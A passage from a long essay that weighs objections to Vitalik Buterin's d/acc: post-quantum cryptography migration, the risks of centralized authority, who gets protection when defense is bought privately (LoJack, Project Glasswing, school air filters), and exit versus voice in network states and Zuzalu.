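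The other findings concern cryptography that people use now, and their details are secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) described weaknesses that researchers at both companies had found in testing and reported to the US government. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's new standards.

Governments coordinated much of the response. On December 2 the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, and two other federal cyber offices said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted industry to upgrade quickly. A day later, NIST (2026) reaffirmed its confidence in its new standards. It will also retire the old methods sooner than planned, though Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* notes that NIST gave no dates. Britain's cyber agency kept its timetable, under which organizations finish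 planning by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and complete the work by 2035.

The American deadlines come from an executive order of June 2026 and a budget office memo. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, federal agencies must move their most sensitive systems to new key exchange by the end of 2030 and to new signatures by the end of 2031, with the rest to follow by 2035. Purchasing rules take effect earlier. New equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from January 1, 2027, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The purchasing rules matter because some hardware is difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and a supplier that redesigns a product for the Pentagon may sell the same product to everyone else.

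A common standard is useful here even to people who distrust the agency that wrote it. A bank gains little from a new kind of signature that its customers' software can't read, so everyone wants to use the same one. In *How to Respond Not if but When*, Knodel (2026) argues that commentators frightened by the rumors overlooked how much cryptographers had already prepared, and gives NIST's process as a particularly good example.

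But private companies are doing much of the work. Cloudflare (2026), which carries a large part of the world's web traffic, moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* reports that 73 percent of browser connections to Cloudflare already use quantum-resistant encryption, but only 18 percent of the servers behind Cloudflare support it. A visit to a website often requires both a connection from the browser to Cloudflare and one from Cloudflare to the server. If the two figures were independent and all servers had equal traffic, only about 13 percent of such visits would be protected the whole way (0.73 × 0.18). The slow adopters are often in healthcare, aviation and industrial control, where equipment is old and budgets for replacing it may be small.

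Private companies even do some of the enforcement. From March 15, 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting the authorities that vouch for websites if the authorities' own keys use a common elliptic-curve method called P-256. IT-Administrator's *Cloudflare und Chrome drücken beim Quantenschutz aufs Gas* reports that visitors to sites that haven't switched to another authority will see a full-page warning. Few regulators could act that fast, but website owners can't remove Google from this role by voting.

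CyberScoop's *Trump executive orders speed up post-quantum migration, boost industry* reports that a federal agency that misses its deadline has to send the budget office an explanation. NIST has also been losing employees. One of its officials told CyberScoop that progress on testing encryption products had come "in spite of the loss" and that the queue would be much shorter if those employees had stayed.

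Ethereum plans to rely on hash functions alone and avoid lattices. In The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), an Ethereum researcher says that Anthropic's papers vindicate this plan. Buterin agreed that the attack left some methods untouched, but he urged researchers to find new foundations for systems that compute on encrypted data, "at least as a backup". A decentralized network can evidently be more cautious than the government in choosing its cryptography. But Ethereum also benefited from a government process, since its main hash function, Keccak, won an earlier NIST contest in 2012.

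The cryptography case supports a narrower objection than the vaccine case does. In cryptography, the state brings groups together and sets demanding requirements for what it buys, but it has not been the main inventor or the fastest to act.

### When the center is the danger

Buterin answers that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He argues that when one authority decides for everyone, its mistakes affect everyone, and that an apparatus decent people build for an emergency remains when worse people take office. He adds that coercion uses up trust that the next emergency will require, and that governments tend to exempt themselves from the rules they impose on others, although their own armed forces may be the most dangerous actors. He thinks advanced AI raises the stakes, and told 80,000 Hours he fears that putting all power into one organization would create a Big Brother "from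 which there is no escape".

In his 2025 essay *d/acc*, Buterin also objects to a milder form of centralization, the secrecy that shields food and vaccine makers from public scrutiny. Operation Warp Speed bought vaccines quickly but left the recipes with the companies, so a supporter of d/acc could reasonably ask whether the public should have got more openness for its $31.9 billion.

His evidence varies in quality. The possible laboratory origin of Covid is the most serious item and the least certain. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded a nonprofit, EcoHealth Alliance, which passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for work on bat coronaviruses. In 2021 an NIH official told Congress that mice in one experiment there had become sicker from a modified virus than from the original, but that the viruses in the funded work were too distantly related to the Covid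 virus to have caused the pandemic. Whether other research caused it is disputed. The CIA judged in January 2025, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. That June, an expert group advising the WHO found that the available evidence favored a jump from animals, and complained that China had not shared the data needed to exclude a laboratory accident. If it was an accident, the lesson would be that governments should supervise such research more closely or stop funding it, and moving it to laboratories that nobody inspects would not make it safer.

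The WHO's delay is much better documented. In March 2020 it told the public that Covid was not airborne. In July, 239 scientists publicly asked health authorities to recognize airborne spread. The WHO changed its position in stages and did not plainly use the word "airborne" until December 2021. It is harder to say how many infections an earlier change would have prevented, because replacing a building's ventilation takes time and many governments would have ignored the advice. Still, Buterin is right that a central authority misled much of the world on a basic point. Most of the scientists who corrected it worked at universities and institutes, many of them public, and Japan's government was already warning people about closed, crowded spaces in March 2020. This is a good argument for having many centers of expertise, and in this case several of them were governments.

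Buterin's claim about mandates is part fact and part forecast. Mandates did meet a backlash. Canadian truckers occupied central Ottawa in early 2022, and the US Supreme Court blocked a vaccine-or-test rule for large employers. Measles vaccination among American kindergartners fell from about 95 percent before the pandemic to 92.5 percent in the 2024–25 school year. Researchers disagree about how much of this decline was caused by mandates, since misinformation and party loyalty changed over the same years. Some evidence supports Buterin. In a German survey from spring 2020, the economist Katrin Schmelz found that people were less willing to go along with several measures, including vaccination, if the government enforced them. But compulsion also worked in the short run. Mills and Rüttenauer found in 2022 that requiring Covid certificates for restaurants and events raised vaccination in France,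 Israel, Italy and Switzerland, though not in Germany. A government may have to choose between more vaccinations this year and more trust in ten years, and nobody has measured that tradeoff well.

The military exemption is Buterin's strongest point about AI. He expects any safety law to exempt the government's own military and the companies that work closely with it. The European Union's AI Act does exempt systems that are exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Militaries can still have their own rules, as the Pentagon has had for autonomous weapons since 2012, but outsiders have much less chance to check whether an army follows them. Buterin also considers militaries the most likely source of a future AI catastrophe, though companies have built the leading models so far. He cites biosecurity as a precedent, and the Soviet Union did run a huge secret biological weapons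 program after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. He prefers building limits into chips, because technical limits are harder to waive for a favored user than legal ones, but somebody would have to make every army's suppliers use those chips.

Cryptography offers a better example of a dangerous center than anything on his Covid list. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. The next year, two researchers at Microsoft showed that whoever had chosen its constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done so, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. The same two agencies are now advising the world on which encryption to adopt. Their advice is more credible this time because outsiders designed the algorithms in the open and other outsiders have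 spent years attacking them. Since this decentralized scrutiny makes the central standard trustworthy, an engineer who cares about decentralization or about good standards has reason to support both.

### Strong states with strong critics

Some writers share Buterin's fear of centralized power but still want a capable central government. On New Year's Day 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen announced "state capacity libertarianism" on his blog. He argued that a strong state need not be large or tyrannical, and that while many American failures come from too much regulation, many others come from a government that can't do what it sets out to do. That April he helped found Fast Grants, which promised scientists a funding decision on Covid research within about 48 hours and gave away more than $50 million. The combination suits d/acc well, because private funders can quickly back unusual ideas while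 a competent government delivers whatever has to reach everyone. Cowen says less about what would stop such a government from surveilling people.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson take up that problem in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). In their account, liberty survives only where state and society are both strong and keep growing stronger in competition with each other. A state that pulls ahead becomes despotic, while one that stays too weak leaves people's lives ruled by custom and feuding clans. Their comparison of Switzerland with Montenegro bears on Buterin's argument from terrain. Both are mountainous and hard to conquer, but the Swiss built common institutions while Montenegrins lived for centuries with blood feuds.

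This gives a test for particular d/acc tools. A zero-knowledge proof that someone qualifies for a benefit lets the state provide it while limiting what the state learns about them. A tool used mainly to hide income from the tax office strengthens citizens against the state but leaves it less able to pay for vaccines. The theory is less helpful for judging how far the balance of power can shift before a country leaves the corridor, because that point is easier to identify in hindsight than in advance.

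Taiwan has gone furthest in pursuing d/acc's aims through government. When masks ran short in February 2020, officials rationed them through national health insurance cards and published each pharmacy's stock online. Volunteer programmers turned the data into maps, building on one that an engineer in Tainan had already made. The government also paid for new production lines, and output rose from around 2 million masks a day to more than 15 million by the spring. Both the rationing and the increase in supply depended on the state.

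Taiwan has also used law for information defense. In 2024, after fake celebrity endorsements spread online, the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and brought together about 450 people, chosen to reflect the population, to discuss what to do. A law passed that July requires platforms to identify their advertisers. Platforms that neglect their duties under the law can share liability for victims' losses. Buterin cites Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising as a good example of law encouraging defense.

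mashbean (2025), the technologist who asked whether such work still counts, leads Taiwan's digital identity wallet project. The wallet is meant to let citizens hold their own credentials, but "centralized institutions, people, and resources" are building it. *The Will of D* calls this a paradox and concludes that the project advances individual sovereignty but still lacks tools for solidarity and a model of governance. Taiwan's record shows why a model of governance matters. In January 2021, after civil society groups objected to the privacy and security risks of an earlier plan for identity cards with chips, the government listened and suspended it.

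Other countries may find this hard to copy. Taiwan is small and rich, has a single national health insurer, and faces a military threat that gives citizens and officials a common purpose. It also had trouble buying Covid vaccines in 2021 and relied on donations from Japan and the United States.

### Which defenses need a government

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer sorted such tasks by how individual contributions combine. He imagined an island called Anarchia, where each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall. The flood comes in at the lowest point, so everyone's protection equals the smallest contribution, min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). For some other public goods the contributions add up, and for others only the largest one counts, max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), as when one laboratory's discovery serves the whole world.

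A task that needs only one good effort can often be done without the state, provided the effort is affordable. For example, someone can write an encrypted messaging program or design a better filter, then publish it. Few people will pay for such work, so an unusually motivated donor makes a large difference. Buterin's two science funds have given away over $400 million, more than the $337 million in pre-pandemic American public investment in mRNA vaccines that Lalani and colleagues traced. Community Notes and prediction markets also need no public money, though governments must keep them legal.

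The same $400 million is about one eightieth of what the United States eventually spent on those vaccines. States therefore have to fund defenses that no donor can afford, such as spare factories and trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. They also have to fund defenses that depend on many local efforts adding up, including wastewater monitoring in every region and clean air in public schools. The same applies to protection that is only as strong as its weakest link, when that link is poor. A small hospital with old servers may simply lack the money to upgrade its encryption, and anyone else who has to buy protection privately can face the same problem. In all these cases a government can pay while companies, universities or local groups do the work, which addresses much of Buterin's worry about central control.

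A state still has to do some tasks itself, such as enforcing building codes for ventilation, because somebody has a reason not to comply. A laboratory that works with dangerous viruses has to admit inspectors even when it would rather not, and a company that let hackers use its machines will seldom compensate the victims unless a court orders it to. Armies are the hardest case because no higher authority can compel them. But in 2023, international inspectors working under a treaty that gave governments the right to inspect one another confirmed that the last declared stockpiles of chemical weapons had been destroyed.

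## Who is protected when defense is bought privately?

When governments don't pay for a defense, people get only as much of it as they can afford. If companies sell air filters and secure computers at market prices, the rich will be protected first, and attackers who find them too hard to harm may target everyone else. D/acc would then mostly protect people who already have power.

No prominent critic has developed this objection against d/acc by name. Nielsen hinted at it by saying he suspected he cared more about inequality than Buterin did. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) warn that AI may widen inequality and criticize "blind faith in markets" to guide technology, but their target is e/acc, and Buterin shares their doubt about markets. The plainest warning comes from a supporter, the digital identity project human.tech,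 which writes in *What is d/acc* (2026) that when defense is "expensive and scarce, power consolidates toward whoever can afford it."

### What one person's protection does to the neighbors

When the rich buy masks, the poor gain something too, because a mask on an infected person protects everyone in the room. When the rich buy encrypted backups of their family photographs, a gap opens, but the poor are no worse off than before. When the rich build a flood wall on one bank of a river, it can push the water onto the other, and the poor may end up worse off than if nobody had built any. A shortage can also make an otherwise harmless purchase harmful. In the spring of 2020, a household that stockpiled medical masks was taking them from nurses.

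LoJack, a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car, has both helped and harmed bystanders, depending on how its maker sold it. If someone steals the car, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow the signal. Nothing on the outside shows that a car has one. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, realized they could therefore measure what one owner's precaution is worth to others. A hidden transmitter doesn't make a thief less likely to choose that car, so if LoJack reduces thefts in a city, all car owners there share the benefit. LoJack began in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994, so the two economists could track how thefts changed as it arrived in different places.

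NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the study, reports that car theft rates fell by 50 percent in Boston after LoJack arrived, by 35 percent in Newark and by almost 20 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other things also changed in those cities, so the economists' estimate that every three LoJacks in a central city prevented one theft a year is more useful. Other crimes hardly changed, which suggests that car thieves didn't switch to burglary.

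Buyers and their insurers received less than 10 percent of the total benefit. A rough calculation shows why. A theft cost about $4,000 on average without LoJack and $1,000 with it. If an owner's risk of theft was 2 percent a year (an assumed figure), LoJack saved that owner about $60 a year, while preventing a third of a theft saved other people about $1,300. Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas an additional LoJack was worth up to 15 times what it cost society. In this case, most of the value went to the neighbors of people who could afford protection, and too few of those people bought it.

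In Mexico, the same device shifted thefts onto other people. From 2002, Ford put LoJack in certain new models in four states, later adding more states and models. Its dealers advertised which models had it, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, found that thefts of the protected cars fell by about 55 percent, but that an increase in thefts of unprotected cars in neighboring states offset most of that drop. The increase was especially large for the same models, which Ford sold there without LoJack. He found no significant change for other cars inside the LoJack states.

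Another detail from Mexico favors hidden protection. Ford paid for only the first year of service, and just 40 percent of the cars still had it at three years old. Thefts stayed just as low, presumably because thieves couldn't tell who had stopped paying.

Computers are often more like the advertised Fords. An attacker can scan millions of machines for a known flaw with very little effort and find the ones their owners have neglected. Economists have much better evidence of displacement for car theft than for ransomware, in which criminals lock an organization's files and demand payment. But gangs that look for easy victims would have good reason to move on from a well-defended bank to a school.

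### When other people are careless

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) describes a burglar who picks one house at random from a neighborhood of ten. If no house has an alarm, each has a 10 percent chance of being burgled. If nine owners put up signs announcing their alarms, a determined burglar will go to the tenth house, whose owner may well be the one who couldn't afford an alarm.

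Their main subject is a different problem, in which other people's carelessness makes being careful less worthwhile. An airline that screens its own bags can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from another airline, as happened over Lockerbie in 1988. In their numerical example, each of two airlines has a 20 percent chance of losing 1,000 to one of its own bags if it doesn't screen them. If one airline doesn't screen, the other also faces a 10 percent chance of a loss from a transferred bag. Screening costs 185. The probabilities are far higher than in real air travel, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

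Screening costs each airline 185. If the other airline screens, screening saves an expected loss of 200, so it is worth buying. If the other doesn't, screening saves only 180, because one time in ten a transferred bag would have destroyed the plane anyway. So if each airline thinks the other won't screen, neither does, and each has an expected loss of 280, when both could have been safe for 185 each.

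Computer networks make this worse, because one infected machine can infect all the others. With the same numbers, protecting a computer that has nine unprotected neighbors is worth only about 77 to its owner (200 × 0.9⁹), and the figure approaches zero as the network grows. So if some organizations can't afford security, even those that can may decide it isn't worth buying.

In this model, a small subsidy, slightly more than 5, would make screening worthwhile for each airline whatever the other did. The subsidy might not have to be permanent, because once everyone in an apartment house has sprinklers, "there is no incentive to dismantle the system," as Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* puts it. The rich therefore have a selfish reason to pay for some of their neighbors' protection.

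Kunreuther and Heal also discuss making careless owners pay for the damage they cause. Buterin's proposal in *d/acc* to make the owners of hacked equipment liable works the same way, and he expects it to give them a broad incentive to secure their machines. It probably would for a bank, but a clinic that can't afford a new server can't respond to the incentive, and after an attack it would owe damages as well. Kunreuther and Heal point out that fines and subsidies can create the same incentive. Somebody has to pay for a subsidy, but poor organizations need that money because they can't pay for security themselves.

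### An illustration: one average, two outbreaks

Buterin's 2042 story, in which filters and voluntary precautions stop a pandemic, gives one compliance rate for the whole population. The following invented example shows what an average can hide. Let the number of people each case infects be

*R* = *R*₀(1 − *f*)(1 − *ce*)

where *R*₀ is the number without any protection, *f* is the share of transmission that air filters prevent, *c* is the share of people who take precautions, and *e* is the share of the remaining infections that the precautions prevent. Suppose *R*₀ is 3, *f* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.6. If 60 percent of people take precautions, *R* is 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks.

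If the population consists of two equal groups that never meet, and 90 percent of people take precautions in one and 30 percent in the other, the average is still 60 percent.

| | Compliance | *R* | New cases in the tenth round of infection, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | 60% | 0.96 | 66 |
| Better-protected group | 90% | 0.69 | 2 |
| Less-protected group | 30% | 1.23 | 793 |

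The last column does not account for immunity, which would eventually slow the growth. Even so, a standard epidemic model predicts that about 35 percent of the less-protected group would catch the disease before the outbreak ended.

Real groups do mix, which gives the better-protected group a stake in the outcome. If a tenth of each person's contacts are with the other group, *R* for the whole population is about 1.12. The outbreak then grows in both groups, and about one case in five is in the better-protected group. In this model, *R* would fall to 1 only if about a third of contacts were between the groups.

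Income could easily produce a divide like this, because staying home costs some people much more than others. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 40 percent of the lowest-paid tenth of private-sector workers had paid sick leave in 2023, against about 95 percent of the highest-paid tenth. The less-protected group could make up the difference with better filters, which would have to prevent about 60 percent of transmission instead of 50 to bring its *R* below 1. But if people buy filters privately, the group that needs better ones is less likely to get them.

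### Hospitals, schools and small firms

The security analyst Wendy Nather coined the term "security poverty line" for the level of money and skill below which an organization can't protect itself properly. Many schools are below it. In 2022 the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps American local governments with security, reported that the average school in its survey spent less than 8 percent of its technology budget on security and that nearly one in five spent less than 1 percent. When the Federal Communications Commission offered schools and libraries $200 million for security over three years, they applied for $3.7 billion.

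Small firms are falling behind by their own account. In a World Economic Forum survey published in 2025, 35 percent of small organizations called their cyber resilience inadequate, seven times the share in 2022, while the share of large organizations saying so had nearly halved. Verizon's breach report for 2025 found ransomware in 88 percent of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses and 39 percent at larger ones. These are shares of breaches, so they don't show that small firms are attacked more often. In a British government survey that year, 74 percent of large businesses reported a breach or attack over twelve months, compared with 43 percent of all businesses. Large firms are more tempting targets and probably detect more of the attacks on them. The gap between small and large firms seems to lie more in how well they can withstand an attack than in how often they are attacked.

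Using Medicare records, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on American hospitals had caused between 42 and 67 deaths among older patients from 2016 to 2021. An attack can also strain hospitals that weren't hit. Dameff and colleagues found that after one disabled a group of San Diego hospitals in May 2021, two nearby emergency departments received about 15 percent more patients a day, and the number who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled. A hospital that pays for good security therefore also protects patients at nearby hospitals, much as a LoJack buyer protects other people's cars.

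Rich organizations can also have weak security that puts others at risk. Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims, belongs to UnitedHealth, one of the largest companies in the world. In February 2024 criminals broke into Change through a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. The attack hurt small medical practices that depended on Change for their income. In an American Medical Association survey, 80 percent of the practices that responded had lost revenue, and 55 percent of owners had used personal money to cover expenses. The practices couldn't have prevented these losses by buying better security for themselves.

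Public provision is also shrinking in places. In 2025 the US government stopped funding the center that had surveyed the schools. The center had given local governments free threat warnings and other help, but it began to require paid membership.

### Who gets clean air

Air filter sales fit this objection. Sun, Kahn and Zheng found in 2017, using records of online purchases in China, that people bought more masks and filters when pollution passed official alert levels. Richer people were more likely to buy the filters, which cost much more than masks and work better.

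In a 2022 study of wildfire smoke in the United States, Burke and colleagues combined data from private air sensors, mobile phones and internet searches. On smoky days, people in rich and poor neighborhoods alike looked up the air quality, but only those in richer neighborhoods also searched more for ways to protect themselves and spent more time at home. Indoor pollution differed by as much as twentyfold between neighboring households. Burke and colleagues expected that relying on people to protect themselves would bring "modest and unequal benefits." Unlike a smoke filter, which protects only the household that uses it, a filter that removes viruses also protects other people from infection. That makes private purchase less unfair, but it also means that people will buy too few filters.

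The pattern can change when the public pays, as it did with ventilation in American public schools. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention surveyed schools in early 2022, after Congress had approved nearly $190 billion in pandemic aid and directed more of it to poorer districts. About 49 percent of high-poverty schools had replaced or upgraded their ventilation systems, compared with 32 percent of schools with mid-level poverty. Protection still varied by location. Nearly 38 percent of city schools used portable high-grade filters in classrooms, compared with fewer than 16 percent of rural schools.

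### Project Glasswing

Supporters of d/acc can reply that software differs from air filters because a fix costs almost nothing to copy. When a programmer fixes a flaw in a widely used program, everyone who updates is safer, whether or not they paid.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a test of this reply, although its announcement doesn't mention d/acc and the project is hardly decentralized, since a single company chooses who may use a powerful tool. In April 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the partners that would use it first: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical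 software also received access.

Apart from the Linux Foundation, the named partners are large companies, several among the richest in the world. It made sense to start with them because their software runs on everyone else's machines. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including some in water, power and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by reach is a sensible way to protect the most people quickly, but smaller organizations such as county hospitals have to wait. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools.

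Anthropic widened access later in the year. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that a successor model would scan code for customers of the company's security product. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explains that these customers see the results but can't use the model directly. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals who qualify. A school without a qualifying professional on staff would need someone else to apply on its behalf.

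This matters because the repairs don't reach everyone. In *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, published in May, Anthropic (2026) said that it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, and that 75 had been fixed. Business customers had used a weaker public model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, though that figure isn't limited to serious flaws, so the comparison is loose. Anthropic attributed the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers, some of whom had asked it to slow its reporting.

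The gap remained in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4 percent of the total were therefore marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September.

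Anthropic's own total for the same date is higher. Anthropic (2026) says on its disclosure dashboard that it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and that maintainers had released fixes for 629, or about 12 percent. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, explains that the larger number includes flaws that maintainers fixed without answering the report. Neither number includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly made to their own products. The public figures therefore understate what the project achieved, but most of what they leave out is work large companies did on their own software.

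Volunteers do much of the checking. Anthropic paid outside firms to review 6,376 findings, and the firms confirmed 94.2 percent as real flaws. But it also sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked to receive every finding. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of 34 reports he assessed or published, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones, and nine were still waiting for a verdict. KIberblick, which runs a much smaller scanner, says it checks every finding before reporting it and that maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the 120 it has found.

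Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. The $35 million fund it announced in August also consists of credits. Credits can pay for a model to draft a repair, which helps, but not for the time a maintainer needs to decide whether the repair is safe. The money went mainly to finding flaws, although Anthropic itself said the shortage was of people to check and fix them.

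A software fix protects only the machines on which it is installed. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry ransomware in March 2017. Two months later, the attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, which were still running unpatched or outdated systems. The fix was free for systems Microsoft still supported, but someone had to test it on old hospital equipment and schedule its installation. These were public hospitals, so taking defense out of the market does not guarantee that it reaches everyone.

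### Does the money go where the aim is?

Supporters of d/acc reply that they favor vaccines with open recipes, cheap devices and shared funding for public goods so that protection doesn't depend on wealth. They would regard a world of private bunkers as a failure.

Some of the evidence supports them. Maria Elena Bottazzi and Peter Hotez developed Corbevax, a Covid vaccine, in Texas with mostly philanthropic money and did not patent it. Biological E, an Indian company, manufactured it, and tens of millions of Indian children received it. The Corsi-Rosenthal box is a similar success in air cleaning. It is a household fan taped to four or five furnace filters, and anyone can copy the design. In 2022, Dal Porto and colleagues tested one that cost about $75 and found that it cleaned air for roughly a tenth of the price of commercial machines.

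Neither success removed the need for a buyer. An open recipe can lower the price and let more factories compete, but someone still has to pay for the doses. The Indian government had reserved 300 million doses of Corbevax in advance, for about $200 million. Elsewhere, poor countries waited while rich ones bought up the early supply of vaccines. Watson and colleagues estimated that, in their first year, vaccines would have prevented 45 percent more deaths in low-income countries if each country had reached the modest target of vaccinating 20 percent of its people.

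Buterin's d/acc funds require projects to share their results, but the grants described in public have mostly paid people to study and invent defenses rather than to supply them. There are exceptions, such as the $15 million that CryptoRelief, the Indian charity Buterin supported, gave UNICEF in 2021 for 160 million syringes. The charity later moved more than ten times as much into research. Research may well do more good per dollar, since a cheaper filter helps everyone who buys one afterwards. But households, schools and clinics must still buy the defenses themselves, and quadratic funding doesn't correct for this, because poor donors can give less.

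Donors could do more with the cheapest defenses. American public schools have about 50 million pupils, or two million classrooms of 25. A $75 air filter box for each classroom would cost $150 million in total, well under half of what Buterin's two science funds have given away. The schools would then have to pay for replacement filters every year or so.

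## Does it favor leaving political communities over reforming them?

Parents who want an air filter in their child's classroom can press the school board to buy one or move the child to a school that already has filters. The economist Albert Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, called the first response voice and the second exit. Loyalty, his third term, makes people stay and complain when they could leave.

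The objection is that d/acc attracts people who would rather leave political communities than reform them. Its founder started a temporary town, many of its supporters spend weeks in similar ones, and some of them hope to build places with their own laws. If gifted engineers put their energy into leaving, they have less for local institutions such as school boards. However, the critics who have written most about this kind of exit were attacking special economic zones and network states, and d/acc may have little in common with those projects beyond some of the same participants.

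### When the complainers leave

Hirschman's idea came from a consulting job in Nigeria. *The Problem of Public Schools in a Liberal Democracy* (2021) recounts that new competition from trucks should have forced the national railway to improve, but its service got worse. The most demanding customers had switched to trucks, so the railway's managers no longer had to listen to them. Because the state covered the railway's losses, losing customers troubled managers less than dealing with angry ones.

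A few departures can do a lot of damage this way. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, of whom 50 go to council meetings. If 40 of those 50 move away, the town loses only 4 percent of its residents but 80 percent of those who go to the meetings.

Hirschman thought Americans were especially inclined to prefer "the neatness of exit over the messiness and heartbreak of voice". Settlers had left Europe instead of fighting its rulers, and their descendants could move west. He observed that people who left soon stopped caring what happened to the places they came from. But he expected that a disadvantaged group would usually need both exit and voice, with some members rising alone and others organizing.

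Political scientists still disagree about whether people get power from being able to leave or from voice, which means pressing for change from within. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, discusses a formal model in which voice works only when backed by a threat to leave. The model's example is Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40 percent of the country's stock market. Even left-wing governments kept taxes on invested capital low because the family could have moved its money abroad. Schoppa replies that people who can't leave can also become powerful, because they have the most reason to organize. He expects leaders to be least responsive when enough people can leave to weaken the protest but too few can leave to worry the leaders.

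A cryptocurrency developer who can work from any country is in something like the Wallenbergs' position, but most people who depend on a public hospital are not. The developer's departure would hurt them most if they had been relying on people like the developer to complain.

### A country that begins online

The investor Balaji Srinivasan published *The Network State* on July 4, 2022. It proposes that online communities acquire land and eventually seek diplomatic recognition. Since no government will recognize a newly invented country, he recommends working up to recognition in stages, which he sets out in the chapter "On Network States."

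A founder begins with a "startup society", an online community whose members agree on a moral point they think the rest of the world gets wrong. In one of the plan's examples, the society bans sugar. Once members can act together, they form a network union. According to a summary by AIER, an American free-market research institute, members also meet in person and build an internal crypto economy before they buy property. They then crowdfund homes, shops and perhaps small towns in many countries, which makes them a network archipelago. A public census on a blockchain lets outsiders check the community's population, income and real estate. The community becomes a network state only when an existing government recognizes it.

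Members agree to the society's rules by signing a "social smart contract", which gives an administrator limited control over their digital accounts. If someone misbehaves, a digital court could freeze their deposit and stop them from opening any door the society owns. The police of the surrounding country would deal with physical crime until the society gained recognition. A recognized founder leads the society and can choose whether to share power. If the founder governs badly, members can leave and start another society.

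Srinivasan argues that people who consent to a government in this way have no further complaint about how it makes decisions. Workers at Ford don't elect the chief executive, and few people mind, because they can quit. He admits that the argument is harder to apply to Google, which is too large to avoid easily, and treats it as an exception. But for the people living in it, a successful network state would be more like Google than Ford. Someone whose home, savings, friends and front-door key all belonged to one society would lose a lot by leaving it, and the ability to leave is the only protection the plan guarantees.

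### Two months in Montenegro

Buterin was the first guest on Srinivasan's The Network State Podcast, in *Vitalik on Starting New Countries, Upgrading Ethereum, and Improving Yourself* (2023). By then Buterin's team was preparing Zuzalu, a "pop-up city" where an online community would live together for a while. He told the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules, that thinking about network states had helped inspire it. Srinivasan's website now credits Zuzalu and its successors with establishing the vocabulary of the network state movement. But in *Why I Built Zuzalu* (2023), Buterin said he had deliberately not built it around Srinivasan's vision or anyone else's.

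About 200 people lived at a resort on the coast of Montenegro from March 25 to May 25, 2023. Buterin wanted something between a hacker house, which holds ten or twenty people for months, and a conference, which holds thousands for a week. The resort was normally expensive, but the organizers got a much lower price by renting a hundred apartments out of season. They budgeted $15 per person per day for a healthy breakfast. Buterin paid for a substantial part of the event, according to the longevity site Lifespan.io's *Vitalik Buterin Exclusive Interview*.

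The organizers had about a dozen people invite others, and shared an application form with Ethereum developers, longevity and biotech researchers, and European rationalists. No more than a third of the residents came from any one country. Many were young, roughly a third were already digital nomads, and the few families with children stayed only a few days. Subsidies helped people without much money attend, but Buterin conceded that these guests were "still quite elite in terms of their social connections".

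The main technical product was Zupass, a zero-knowledge proof of residence that let residents answer polls anonymously. It was clunky at first but improved quickly as they complained about it, which is a good example of voice. Residents also organized their own talks, karaoke and cold morning swims. They made little use of crypto payments, and nobody considered running the place through a DAO, an organization whose rules are written in blockchain software.

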